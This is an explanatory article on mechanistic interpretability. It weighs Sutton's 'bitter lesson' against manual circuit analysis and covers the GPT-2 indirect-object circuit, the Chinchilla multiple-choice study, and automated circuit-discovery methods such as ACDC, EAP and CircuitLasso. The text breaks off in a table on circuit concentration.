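# The bitter lesson and manual circuit analysis in mechanistic interpretability

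## What are the bitter lesson and circuit analysis?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a neural network computes by examining its internal parts. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training data, and an automatic procedure then adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts influence one another, until the output is good enough. Nobody writes the steps the finished network carries out, so researchers have to work them out afterwards.

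In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) count a network as understood when people can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal such as controlling it. They divide the work into three steps: splitting the network into simpler parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposal. In manual circuit analysis, researchers carry out these steps through their own experiments and judgement, one behaviour at a time. This is slow, and critics who doubt that it can keep pace with growing models often cite "The Bitter Lesson", a short 2019 essay on a different subject.

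### Sutton's essay

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge, and by a large margin. He explained that the price of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, but researchers treat their computing power as fixed because a research project is short. With fixed computing power, expert knowledge is one of the few ways to improve results. Over a slightly longer period, the available computation grows enormously, and the methods that can use it gain the advantage.

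Sutton gives four cases. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to exploit human understanding of the game, but in 1997 a program built on massive search (trying out huge numbers of possible moves) beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Those researchers objected that brute force was not a general strategy and not how people play. Go researchers also put great effort into avoiding search, and the breakthrough came about twenty years after chess, from combining search at scale with learning, in which a program played against itself to find out which positions are good. In speech recognition, some entrants in a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. They lost to statistical models that did much more computation, and deep learning later relied even less on human knowledge and used even more computation.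 Early computer vision described images through edges, generalised cylinders and hand-designed descriptors known as SIFT features. Modern networks discard all of these and use convolution (applying the same small filter across the whole image) and a few built-in invariances.

Sutton sees the same pattern in all four cases. Building in human knowledge always helps in the short term and pleases the researcher. Later the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge may even hold back progress, until somebody scales up search or learning, the two methods that he thinks can make use of unlimited computation. He concedes that building in knowledge and scaling computation need not conflict, but he thinks they do in practice, because time spent on one is time not spent on the other, and because hand-built knowledge complicates a system in ways that make it harder to scale.

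Sutton ends the essay by calling the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and urging researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about them, such as simple accounts of space, objects or symmetry. He argues that designers should build in only the methods that can discover such complexity, and that the search should be "by our methods, not by us".

Sutton's chess example is less clear-cut than he suggests. In notes on the essay, Michael Nielsen points out that Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov, examined roughly 200 million positions per second but scored them with about 8,000 features, many of which came from expert knowledge of chess. One of them, which adjusted the value of a rook standing behind a pawn that could capture, was critical in the second game of the match. Nielsen sees Deep Blue as a hybrid of search and expert knowledge. He accepts that AlphaZero,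 a later DeepMind program that started from the rules alone, supports Sutton's long-run claim, but he guesses, while admitting he has no evidence, that the same approach tried in 1997 would have lost badly to Deep Blue. He also objects that "ultimately" in Sutton's thesis could mean five years or a hundred. That vagueness matters to anyone who needs an explanation of a particular model before its release.

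Sutton writes about how to build capable systems. He never mentions interpretability or says how people should study a system that already exists. Other people have inferred that the lesson applies to circuit analysis. That inference needs care, because studying a feature that a network has learned is different from designing one. In vision, Sutton objects to researchers putting edges into a system by hand. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined an image network and found that its early layers had learned detectors for edges and curves from data.

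Interpretability researchers also share part of Sutton's premise. Sharkey and colleagues argue that people's intuitions about how a task must be solved are a poor guide to how a network solves it. For example, a small network trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) learned a method based on Fourier transforms instead of adding and carrying as a person would, and researchers recognised the method only in retrospect. Sutton's passage about the contents of minds is the part of his essay most relevant to interpretability. If what a network has learned is endlessly complex, no short description of it will be complete. But Sutton addressed that passage to designers deciding what to build into their systems.

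### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text and assigns a score, called a logit, to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A higher logit means a higher probability. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers.

The model first turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer computes something from these lists, adds the result to them, and passes the updated lists to the next layer. The list of numbers that a layer produces for a given input is an *activation*. For example, GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, produces a new activation at each of its 12 layers for the word "Mary" in a particular sentence.

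Each layer computes with two kinds of parts, *attention heads* and *neurons*. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. For each token, a head calculates how much weight to give the other tokens available to it and copies information from them in those proportions. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer, 144 in all. Neurons are in a block called the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, which processes each position separately. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum.

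If h stands for the activation, a single layer ℓ does the following, leaving aside a rescaling step:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + [what the attention heads add] + [what the MLP adds]

Each head and MLP adds its output to a running total, so the final activation equals the original token's numbers plus the sum of those outputs. It therefore makes sense to ask how much of the answer came from one particular head.

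### Features and superposition

A *feature* is a direction in the activations that represents one recognisable property of the input or output. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, or in the simplest case a single neuron. For example, in InceptionV1, the image classifier that Olah and colleagues studied, certain neurons fire on curved boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at a different orientation.

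In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require more than a correlation between a feature and a property. Turning the feature up or down should also change the behaviour connected with it. They caution that although researchers have found a direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing requests, this does not establish that the direction is the only place, or the only form, in which the model represents refusal.

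*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which each neuron fires only for a specific thing, such as the colour red or a left-facing curve. Real networks also contain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues found no subtle property that these share. Polysemantic neurons make tracing much harder because when a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections that nobody can consider individually.

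The leading explanation for neurons that respond to several unrelated things is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. Olah and colleagues found an example in InceptionV1, where one layer contains a clean car detector and the next layer spreads the car feature across neurons that mainly detect dogs. Superposition is possible because an n-dimensional space has room for only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but exponentially many at almost right angles. Features stored in these directions interfere with each other somewhat, but this is often tolerable when they rarely occur together.

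Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks with enough neurons for all their features, so finding such neurons does not show that superposition caused them.

### Circuits, patching and faithfulness

A *circuit* is a set of network parts and the connections between them that together carry out one behaviour. In InceptionV1, for example, a car detector takes input from wheel and window detectors in earlier layers. It has positive weights for wheels at the bottom of its field of view and windows at the top.

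The standard example of circuit analysis in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads, which together, in effect, find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the one that is left.

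The two examples use "circuit" at different levels of detail. In Olah and colleagues' circuits, the nodes are features, each with its own meaning. In Wang and colleagues' circuit, the nodes are attention heads, which, like neurons, can do several unrelated jobs. A circuit of heads therefore shows which heads matter, but researchers still have to work out separately what each one does.

*Patching* means replacing an activation with one from another input to see whether the output changes. Researchers choose a measure of the behaviour and compare two runs:

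effect = measure in the normal run − measure in the run with the replaced activation

The measure for the Mary sentence is the gap between the logits of the two names. Over 100,000 such sentences, the gap in GPT-2 small averages 3.56 in favour of the correct name, and the model gives that name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. To test a head, a researcher can replace its activation with the one it produces when the same sentence contains three unrelated names. If the gap collapses, the head was carrying information that the answer depends on. A small change is harder to interpret, because Wang and colleagues found heads that take over the job only when the heads that normally do it are disabled.

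*Faithfulness* is how closely an explanation or extracted circuit matches what the full model computes. To test it on the Mary sentence, Wang and colleagues kept their 26 heads running, replaced the activations of the other heads with averages over sentences with random names, and checked whether the correct name still won. They also asked whether the circuit contained every part the model uses for the task and no irrelevant ones. The circuit beat a simpler candidate but failed the hardest of these tests. Partial success is normal, and Barez and colleagues write that a circuit typically accounts for 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, though they cite no source for the range. They also complain that researchers give more attention to whether an explanation is understandable than to whether it is faithful, which rewards persuasive explanations over correct ones.

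### From image models to language models

Researchers inspected single neurons by hand in the mid-2010s, first in image networks and then in networks that process text. The circuits programme began in March 2020, when Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, made three claims that they called speculative: features are the basic units of neural networks, weights connect them into circuits, and similar features and circuits recur across different networks. They had spent thousands of hours on individual neurons and said they had only scratched the surface of a single vision model. Their evidence for recurrence was anecdotal, but they had much stronger evidence for curve detectors. For example, they set a network's weights by hand according to their own account of the circuit, and the resulting detectors behaved much like the originals. In December 2021, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic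 extended the approach to transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. In a two-layer model without MLPs, they found a pair of heads that continues repeated patterns, so that after A B C A B the model predicts C. A March 2022 paper in the same series, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, proposed that these "induction heads" might be the main mechanism by which models learn from their context. The study of GPT-2 small came later that year. By mid-2024, researchers were using sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as a few active features, on models with billions of parameters.

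The GPT-2 study gives an idea of the labour involved. Five authors explained how a model with 144 attention heads completes one type of sentence. They left the MLPs unexamined, although the model could no longer do the task when they disabled every MLP after the first layer. Barez and colleagues now call manual inspection impractical at current model sizes, but insist that human judgement remains essential. Both can be true only if people can hand over part of the work and keep the rest. The dispute over the bitter lesson in interpretability is about how much of the work of explaining models computation can take over as the models grow, and what is left for people to do.

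## How is a circuit worked out by hand, and which steps can a program take over?

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, found that several published circuit studies followed much the same routine. The researchers chose a behaviour, wrote prompts that bring it out, and picked a metric to measure it. They decided how finely to divide the network, for instance into attention heads or single neurons, and represented it as a graph of parts and connections. They then ran patching experiments repeatedly to remove whatever the behaviour did not need. The remaining parts and connections formed the circuit, but the researchers still had to work out what each part did. They often repeated the process with slightly different prompts before they were satisfied.

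Conmy and colleagues automated the patching experiments and left the other steps to people. The study of GPT-2 small is a good example of each step, partly because developers have since tested most of their programs against its result.

### Choosing the prompts

Wang and colleagues chose sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" partly because the rule for completing them is easy to write down. They wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects, using only names that GPT-2 small encodes as a single token. They measured the gap between the two names' logits and the probability of the correct name, which averaged 49%.

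Patching also needs a second set of prompts to take the replacement activations from. The simplest way to disable a head is to set its output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts of the network may rely on the head's usual output. Wang and colleagues tried this and got noisy results. Replacing the output with its average over other Mary sentences removes too little, because the average keeps whatever those sentences share, such as the fact that one name occurs twice. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. They also averaged within one template at a time, since the same position may hold a verb in one template and a noun in another.

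Other tasks need different comparison sentences. In a study that Conmy and colleagues use as an example, Michael Hanna and two co-authors gave GPT-2 small sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which the model completes with a number above 17. Their comparison sentences did not favour any particular two-digit ending.

### Tracing back from the answer

Wang and colleagues found it easiest to start at the output and work backwards. They used *path patching*, a variant of patching that replaces a head's activation only along chosen routes through the network. If the route runs straight from a head to the logits, the experiment measures the head's direct effect on the answer, excluding any effect through other heads.

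Their first pass picked out a few heads in the last layers. Patching three of them, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the layer, then the head's number within it), made the logit gap drop sharply. These heads gave the correct name 59% of their attention on average, which suggested that they copy whichever name they attend to. To test this, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. They called these the name mover heads. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, do the reverse and lower the logits of the names they attend to. Wang and colleagues guess that these two help the model avoid overconfident mistakes, but did not test this.

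Wang and colleagues next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". A head's attention depends on the query it computes at the current position, so they patched the paths leading into the name movers' queries. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 stood out. These heads attend mostly to the second "John", and patching them shifts some of the name movers' attention back to the first "John". The researchers then built prompts in which the name and its position gave conflicting information. They found that the four heads pass on both, and that position has the larger effect.

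These four heads never attend to the first "John", so they must get its position from somewhere earlier in the model. Another round of path patching found heads that act at the second "John". Some attend to the first "John". Others are induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, and these attend to the word just after it. Induction heads depend on other heads that record which token came before, and a further search found those too. In this circuit the model uses the induction heads' output as a pointer to a position, but Wang and colleagues did not work out how.

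Wang and colleagues found the last class by accident. To check that they had not missed any copies, they disabled all the name movers at once. The logit gap fell by only 5%, because eight other heads took over. The researchers suspect that dropout is the cause. This training technique randomly switches off parts of a network, which encourages the network to develop backups.

The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. The patching was systematic enough for a program to do. The rest of the work was guessing what a group of heads might be doing and designing an experiment to test each guess.

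### Testing the whole circuit

Wang and colleagues scored the finished circuit on three measures, starting with faithfulness. With everything outside the circuit averaged out, the logit gap between the names came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit recovers 87% of the behaviour. But a smaller circuit without the backup heads and the negative heads came within 0.1, which shows that a circuit can score well on faithfulness and still leave out parts that the model uses.

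The second measure, completeness, is meant to catch this. If a model contains two separate circuits that can each do the same job, an explanation that describes only one of them is still perfectly faithful. The omission shows up only when researchers disable that circuit and the model still does the job. A complete circuit should therefore behave like the full model whenever the same parts of the circuit are disabled in both. A full check means trying every subset of the circuit, which for 26 heads is about 67 million subsets, even before separating the positions at which each head acts. Wang and colleagues tested a sample instead. Random subsets and whole classes of heads produced only small mismatches. But when they searched for the worst case by adding one head at a time, they found subsets where the circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09, nearly the whole of the original gap.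 Most of these subsets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

The third measure was whether every head was needed. Each one contributed at least 1% of the original logit gap in some setting, which is a low bar.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to make a prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, then repeating the correct name should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the rate at which GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the correct one from 0.7% to 23%. An extra mention of John in the same place did not raise the rate. Wang and colleagues concede that somebody could have found this weakness without the circuit. They also found that the heads in layers 7 and 8 attend to the extra "Mary", which their account does not cover.

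### The multiple-choice study of Chinchilla

GPT-2 small has 117 million parameters. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried the same approach at Google DeepMind on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion. They studied how it answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering subjects from high-school biology to accounting. The model must both know the answer and give the letter next to it. When it had to give the letter, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, about what guessing would achieve, and the 70-billion version scored 68%. Lieberum and colleagues looked only at how the model finds the letter, not at how it knows the answer.

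Lieberum and colleagues first measured how much each part contributes directly to the logits of A, B, C and D. This takes a single run, because every head and MLP adds to the same running total. Over 128 prompts, 32 attention heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80% of the positive contributions. These 45 parts are under 1% of Chinchilla's 5,120 heads and 80 MLPs. Patching all 45 together from a prompt with a different correct letter carried over most of the model's performance. When they patched the parts one at a time, the two heads with the largest direct contribution had a much smaller total effect, and they had no satisfying explanation for this.

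They then grouped the heads by where they attend, though the groups were not sharply separated. Some heads attend to the correct letter, some attend evenly to all four letters, and some nearly always attend to the same letter whatever the answer is. A final group appears to amplify information already present. The researchers had thought the model might attach each letter to its answer text and read it from there, as an induction head would, but the heads attend to the letters themselves.

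The hardest part was explaining what the "correct letter" heads respond to. Lieberum and colleagues compressed the numbers each head uses to match the answer to its letter down to three dimensions without hurting performance. They guessed that these dimensions stand for "the Nth item in a list", and tested the guess by changing the prompts. Removing the introductory sentence, or replacing the line breaks between the options with full stops or semicolons, made no significant difference. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss (the experiment's measure of prediction error). Chinchilla itself did badly with 1, 2, 3 and 4 as labels, so that test is weak evidence for or against the explanation. Lieberum and colleagues concluded that the heads combine a fairly general sense of position in a list with something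 specific to the familiar letters.

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a guest commentary, criticizes this study as an "intensive, months-long effort" whose result weakened when the task format changed only slightly. The paper itself calls the work "very labor intensive" but gives no duration, and the commentary cites no source for "months-long". The result did weaken when the letters changed, but the commentary leaves out the format changes that made no difference. It could also have said more about how little of the circuit the study covers. Lieberum and colleagues traced the last stage, did some preliminary work on the heads that feed it, and left the rest undiscovered.

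In Lieberum and colleagues' study, finding the important parts worked about as well at 70 billion parameters as it had at 117 million, but working out what those parts represent was slow and only partly successful. They note that the field as a whole has moved more slowly on that question. They tried to describe the heads' behaviour in short pseudocode, but the names in it were only approximately right. They thought a description accurate enough to predict what happens with options labelled 1, 2, C and D would probably have to stay in terms of matrices.

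### Pruning the graph automatically

The program that Conmy and colleagues wrote is called ACDC, for Automatic Circuit Discovery. A person gives it a set of prompts, a matching set of corrupted prompts, a graph of the model and a threshold, τ. It starts with the whole graph and visits the parts in order from output to input. At each part it takes the incoming connections one by one, replaces what flows through the connection with its value from the corrupted prompt, and runs the model to see how much the output has moved. It deletes the connection for good if

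D(full model ‖ circuit without the connection) − D(full model ‖ circuit with it) < τ

where D is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A higher threshold deletes more connections and leaves a smaller circuit.

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on circuits that people had already worked out. For completing a range of years, it kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 connections in GPT-2 small. The earlier study had found all 68 by hand, and they covered all five types of component in its circuit. For the Mary sentences, Wang and colleagues had already identified every head in the recovered circuit that Conmy and colleagues show.

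Conmy and colleagues also say that ACDC "is not robust". Its results depended heavily on the choice of corrupted prompts. On two tiny transformers that researchers had built to carry out a known algorithm, it did poorly with corrupted activations but recovered the circuit perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, the opposite of what worked best for Wang and colleagues. In one case, even the order in which it visited the connections changed the outcome.

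ACDC also takes a lot of compute, because it needs a separate run of the model for every connection it tests. GPT-2 small requires about 32,000 runs over the set of prompts. The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of parts, so Chinchilla, with 5,200 heads and MLPs, has more than 13 million.

### Estimating the effects from gradients

*Attribution patching* avoids most of these runs by estimating the effect of each patch. The estimate uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the measured behaviour changes when an activation changes slightly. For a connection whose activation is e,

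effect of patching ≈ (e in the corrupted run − e in the normal run) · (gradient of the measure with respect to e)

Two forward passes, one on the corrupted prompt and one on the normal prompt, give the first bracket for every connection. One backward pass, the operation that computes gradients during training, gives the second. These three passes replace about 32,000 in GPT-2 small, and the number stays the same for a model with more connections.

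In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) turned this into a search method called *edge attribution patching*, or EAP. It scores every connection, ranks them by the size of their scores and keeps the top ones. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024), which studies a language model that is not a transformer, describes how to choose the number to keep by using a binary search to find the smallest set that still reaches a chosen level of performance.

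Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on three tasks, again treating the circuits that people had found by hand as the right answer. EAP did better on two of them, and ACDC, judged by KL divergence, did better on the third. The researchers could run exact patching of every connection only on the smallest model, a toy for completing Python documentation, because it cost too much even on GPT-2 small. (They also write that the number of runs ACDC needs grows exponentially with the number of parts. By its published algorithm it tests each connection once, so the growth is closer to a square. That is still far worse than a constant.)

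EAP's success is surprising because its estimates are poor. On the Python task they explained only about a quarter of the variation in the true patching effects (R² = 0.27) and overstated them by roughly a factor of two. In the worst cases, Syed and colleagues found that the behaviour levels off as an activation moves towards its corrupted value, which the gradient at the starting point does not capture. Perhaps the estimates are still accurate enough to rank connections. Syed and colleagues recommend using EAP first and then running ACDC on the remaining connections, a combination that beat EAP alone on the Python task.

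EAP also can't use KL divergence from the original model as its measure. The KL divergence between a model and itself is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient there is zero and every connection gets a score of zero. A researcher therefore has to design a measure for the task, such as the logit gap between two names.

### Newer search methods

Later variants have mostly tried to improve the estimate. EAP-IG (2024) averages the gradient at several points between the corrupted and the normal activation, which deals with the levelling-off but requires more passes. EAP-GP replaces the straight line between the two activations with a path that adapts to the model, and takes about twice as much computation as EAP-IG.

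In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) used regression instead of patching. Their method, CircuitLasso, records activations from ordinary runs and finds a small set of earlier parts that predicts each later part. It does this with Lasso, a form of linear regression with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to exactly zero. The nonzero coefficients are the connections. Because information in a transformer flows only forwards, the method allows connections only from earlier parts to later ones.

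They tested it on InterpBench, a collection of small transformers whose true circuits are known, using 16 artificial tasks and the Mary sentences. They measured error as the number of connections that differ from the true circuit.

| Method | Mean error | Mean time per task |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 seconds |
| EAP-IG | 2.98 | 49.1 seconds |
| CircuitLasso, linear | 3.16 | 16.3 seconds |
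| CircuitLasso, nonlinear | 2.84 | about 60 seconds |

CircuitLasso's advantage is speed, and its accuracy is about the same. Yin and colleagues also describe the gain this way, claiming comparable accuracy but not statistical equivalence. Of CircuitLasso's mistakes, 81% were connections it missed. The difference in speed hardly matters for small models, where each task takes under a minute. It matters more when the parts are learned features, which can number tens of thousands per layer. In an experiment on removing gender bias from a classifier, using the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2, CircuitLasso took 107 seconds and a method based on patching took 908.

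CircuitLasso is fast, but it only observes the model and doesn't intervene on it, so its regression can link two parts that vary together even when neither influences the other. In one example Yin and colleagues give from their own circuits, a GPT-2 small feature for words ending in "-self" appears to depend on one for hunger and thirst, probably because the two often occur in the same sentences. They warn readers not to take the strength of a connection as its exact causal effect. The natural way to use CircuitLasso would be to run the quick regression first and then patch the connections it keeps, much as Syed and colleagues proposed running ACDC after EAP.

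By July 2026, thirteen search methods had been collected in CircuitKIT, a software library presented in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026). With four lines of code, a user can give it a model's name and get a scored circuit. Only six of the methods have been tested on several families of models, and the other seven have been tested only on GPT-2 and the Mary sentences.

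Seth and colleagues think the practical bottleneck is now the prompts. EAP and related methods need each example as a pair of prompts, one normal and one corrupted, that differ only in the information under study. Such pairs already exist for the Mary sentences, but someone has to construct them for a spreadsheet of customer questions. Seth and colleagues say this has largely confined circuit research to a few standard tasks. CircuitKIT lets users describe the pairing in a template and then builds the corrupted prompts. It also includes two methods that need no pairs. One learns which parts of the model can be switched off while preserving its performance. This method takes less preparation but more computation, since it trains for 1,000 rounds by default.

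### Can the scores be trusted?

A program that searches for circuits is only as good as the score it uses to identify them, and those scores have several known problems.

The most basic problem with faithfulness scores is that they depend on how researchers disable everything outside the circuit. They can set activations to zero, replace them with an average, or swap in values from another prompt, and nothing in the model determines which is right. Seth and colleagues report, citing earlier work, that changing this one choice can reverse the ranking of search methods. Since each research group's software has its own choice built in, a faithfulness of 87% in one paper and 80% in another may not be comparable. CircuitKIT reports several checks side by side, which shows the disagreement but doesn't resolve it.

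A second weakness is that published scores rarely come with error bars. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes the usual practice as running a few thousand tests and reporting a single number, often after looking at the results along the way and adjusting the test set. He gives a standard formula for how many tests a score between 0 and 1 needs. To be within ε of the true value with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

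n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With 95% confidence, 2,000 tests pin a score down to within about three percentage points, and getting within one point takes over 18,000. The formula is cautious, and methods that account for how much the results actually vary needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in Asiaee's experiments. The formula also assumes that researchers fix the number of tests in advance, so somebody who keeps checking and stops when the result looks good needs a wider margin, which Asiaee also works out. When he applied this to circuits for the Mary sentences, some of the apparent differences between methods were too small to distinguish from chance.

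Asiaee also points out that a score applies to a particular mix of tests. If the experimenter swaps one internal variable in ten between two runs, the score measures how well an explanation holds up under mild disturbance. Swapping half of them is a much harsher test. Both are legitimate, but if a paper reports only the score, readers can't tell how much disturbance the explanation was tested under.

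A circuit may also fail to describe what the model does on prompts other than those used to find it. The 26-head circuit describes how GPT-2 small handles 15 templates, but adding one sentence about Mary produced behaviour that the circuit did not describe. Chinchilla's correct-letter heads behaved as expected with A, B, C and D, and less so with other letters. A program has the same problem, because it returns a circuit for whatever prompts it gets without showing how well that circuit applies to others.

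None of these programs can guarantee that it has found the best circuit. With 32,000 connections there are 2 to the power of 32,000 possible circuits, far too many to try, so ACDC prunes greedily and the gradient methods rank connections and cut the low-ranked ones. Wang and colleagues also had too many possibilities to try when they tested for completeness, and they found failures only when they searched for them deliberately. A good score from a few random checks is therefore weak evidence that nothing is missing from the circuit.

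That leaves comparison with known answers, which are scarce. Syed and colleagues admit that the human circuits they scored against are imperfect, and that this kind of test works only for behaviours people have already explained. InterpBench avoids the first problem because its circuits are known by design, but they are small and largely artificial. Much of the evidence for automatic search is still how well it reproduces a handful of circuits that researchers worked out by hand around 2022 and 2023, on models that were small even then.

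### What is left for people

Within those limits, programs have taken over the search for parts and connections. For a standard task on a small model, a program can now find them in under a minute, where a researcher once needed many rounds of patching. People still choose the behaviour, the prompts, the measure and the level of detail, and they still explain what each part does.

The search methods do not perform that last step. The Mamba study calls this their major downside, since they show which tokens matter but do not otherwise interpret the nodes they find. ACDC found 68 connections but did not explain how the model compares two years. Conmy and colleagues knew what those connections meant because an earlier team had worked it out, and they named automatic interpretation as a direction for future research. Three years later, CircuitLasso's users still read the features it ranked and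 picked out by hand the ones connected with gender. Yin and colleagues' timings do not include that reading.

A language model could in principle do the reading, and several groups are building agents that plan and run interpretability experiments on their own. It is hard to tell whether they succeed. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes GPT-5's explanation of the Mary circuit, which lists name movers, induction heads and heads that suppress the repeated name, much as Wang and colleagues described them. GPT-5 also calls these the "canonical heads" from published work and credits that work to Anthropic, though Wang and colleagues were at Redwood Research and the University of California, Berkeley. GPT-5 seems to have been recalling the literature, a little inaccurately, and an answer recalled that way is no evidence that it could explain a circuit nobody has written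 about.

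## What is the bitter-lesson argument against manual circuit analysis, and does it hold?

Programs can now find the parts of a circuit quickly, but people still have to work out what the parts do. Critics argue that this work will grow as models get larger, until people can't keep up.

Thane Ruthenis, a researcher who works on the theory of AI agents, thinks reverse-engineering networks scales poorly because a bigger model needs more human work. To avoid this, his September 2025 *Research Agenda* proposes building a process that compresses a large body of data into a model of the world. The model would be written in a symbolic language such as Python, so people could read it as they read a large computer program.

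Aryaman Arora, an interpretability researcher, made the argument about computation in social media posts in December 2024. He suggested that the field could get useful explanations of language models by using much more compute on automatic explanation, without understanding the models any better. He does not mind whether an explanation recovers the truth about the network, as long as it accounts for its behavior.

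In their 2025 AI Frontiers commentary, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue from the complexity of models and do not cite Sutton. They doubt that anyone could explain a model with terabytes of weights in about a paragraph. This argument would also count against automatic explanations if people had to read them, so it needs to be treated separately from the bitter-lesson argument.

The versions about labour and computation fit together into one argument:

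1. Explaining a behaviour by manual circuit analysis takes a lot of skilled human work.
2. Larger models have more behaviours to explain, and each one may be harder to explain.
3. Researchers' time grows much more slowly than the computation that goes into models.
4. Other methods can produce explanations using computation in place of human work.

Conclusion: manual circuit analysis will explain a shrinking share of what models do, and methods that improve with computation will replace it.

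### How much work an explanation takes

Few people dispute that explaining a circuit takes a lot of human work. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists a "deficit of automation" among the field's main challenges and adds that a specialist has to interpret the results of each case separately. But researchers rarely report how many hours a circuit took them. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) reports hours, but for evaluating interpretability research rather than doing it. Evaluating a replication of a known result, such as the circuit for the Mary sentences, took 1.0 hour. Evaluating an open-ended question, such as how a model detects sarcasm, took 2.3 hours, and evaluating a code repository written by people took 3.35.

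Researchers may not have to analyse each new model from scratch. *Unboxing the Black Box* suggests that transferring knowledge between models and architectures could greatly speed up circuit analysis. Induction heads are the best candidate for this, because researchers have found heads that continue repeated patterns in models with up to 13 billion parameters. Someone who recognises one in a new model can skip much of the search.

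Recognising a head does not explain everything it does, however. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a published dialogue between researchers, the participants estimated that replacing an induction head with a few lines of code that do strict induction would recover only 10–20% of what the head contributes to the model's predictions. A catalogue of familiar parts would save time, but most of the detail would still need explaining.

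### Are larger models harder to explain?

Larger models do more. For example, only the larger of the two versions of Chinchilla had a multiple-choice behaviour worth explaining. Barez and colleagues warn that the "interpretability gap", the difference between what models do and what people understand about how they do it, may widen as models grow.

It is less clear that each behaviour also gets harder to explain. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, gives three reasons to expect this. The first is certain, since a larger model has more layers and parts, which can combine in more ways. The survey presents the other two as possibilities. Superposition may be more severe, which would make individual features harder to isolate, and a single output token may depend on more heads, which would make it harder to attribute the token to any one of them.

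Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether scale affects how easily people can interpret single neurons in image models. They thought larger models might be easier to interpret, since a network with more units has less need to store several features in one. They compared nine models, ranging from 6.8 million parameters (GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1) to 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

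The study tested 84 randomly chosen units from each model. Crowd workers saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that did not, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers. With natural images as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing, and scores were slightly lower for the newest designs than for GoogLeNet. Scores dropped sharply for all the models when the test images were less extreme.

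The study is usually seen as bad news for interpretability because far more data and a thirteenfold increase in model size did not make the units easier to interpret. For the bitter-lesson argument, it also matters that the units did not become much harder to interpret. The study tested only single units in image models that are very small by today's standards, so it can't show what happens to circuits in language models.

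Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared circuits in two families of language models that use different kinds of attention. In the Pythia models, each head computes its own keys and values, the numbers it uses to match tokens and copy information from them. In the Qwen2.5 models, groups of heads share one set of keys and values to save memory, a design called *grouped-query attention*. Venkatesh disabled heads one after another, starting with those whose removal did the most damage, and counted how many it took to destroy 80% of the model's performance on a task. A low count means that the circuit is concentrated in a few heads.

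| Model | Parameters | Mary sentences | Repeated patterns | Facts such as capital cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160 million | 5 | no working circuit | 135 |
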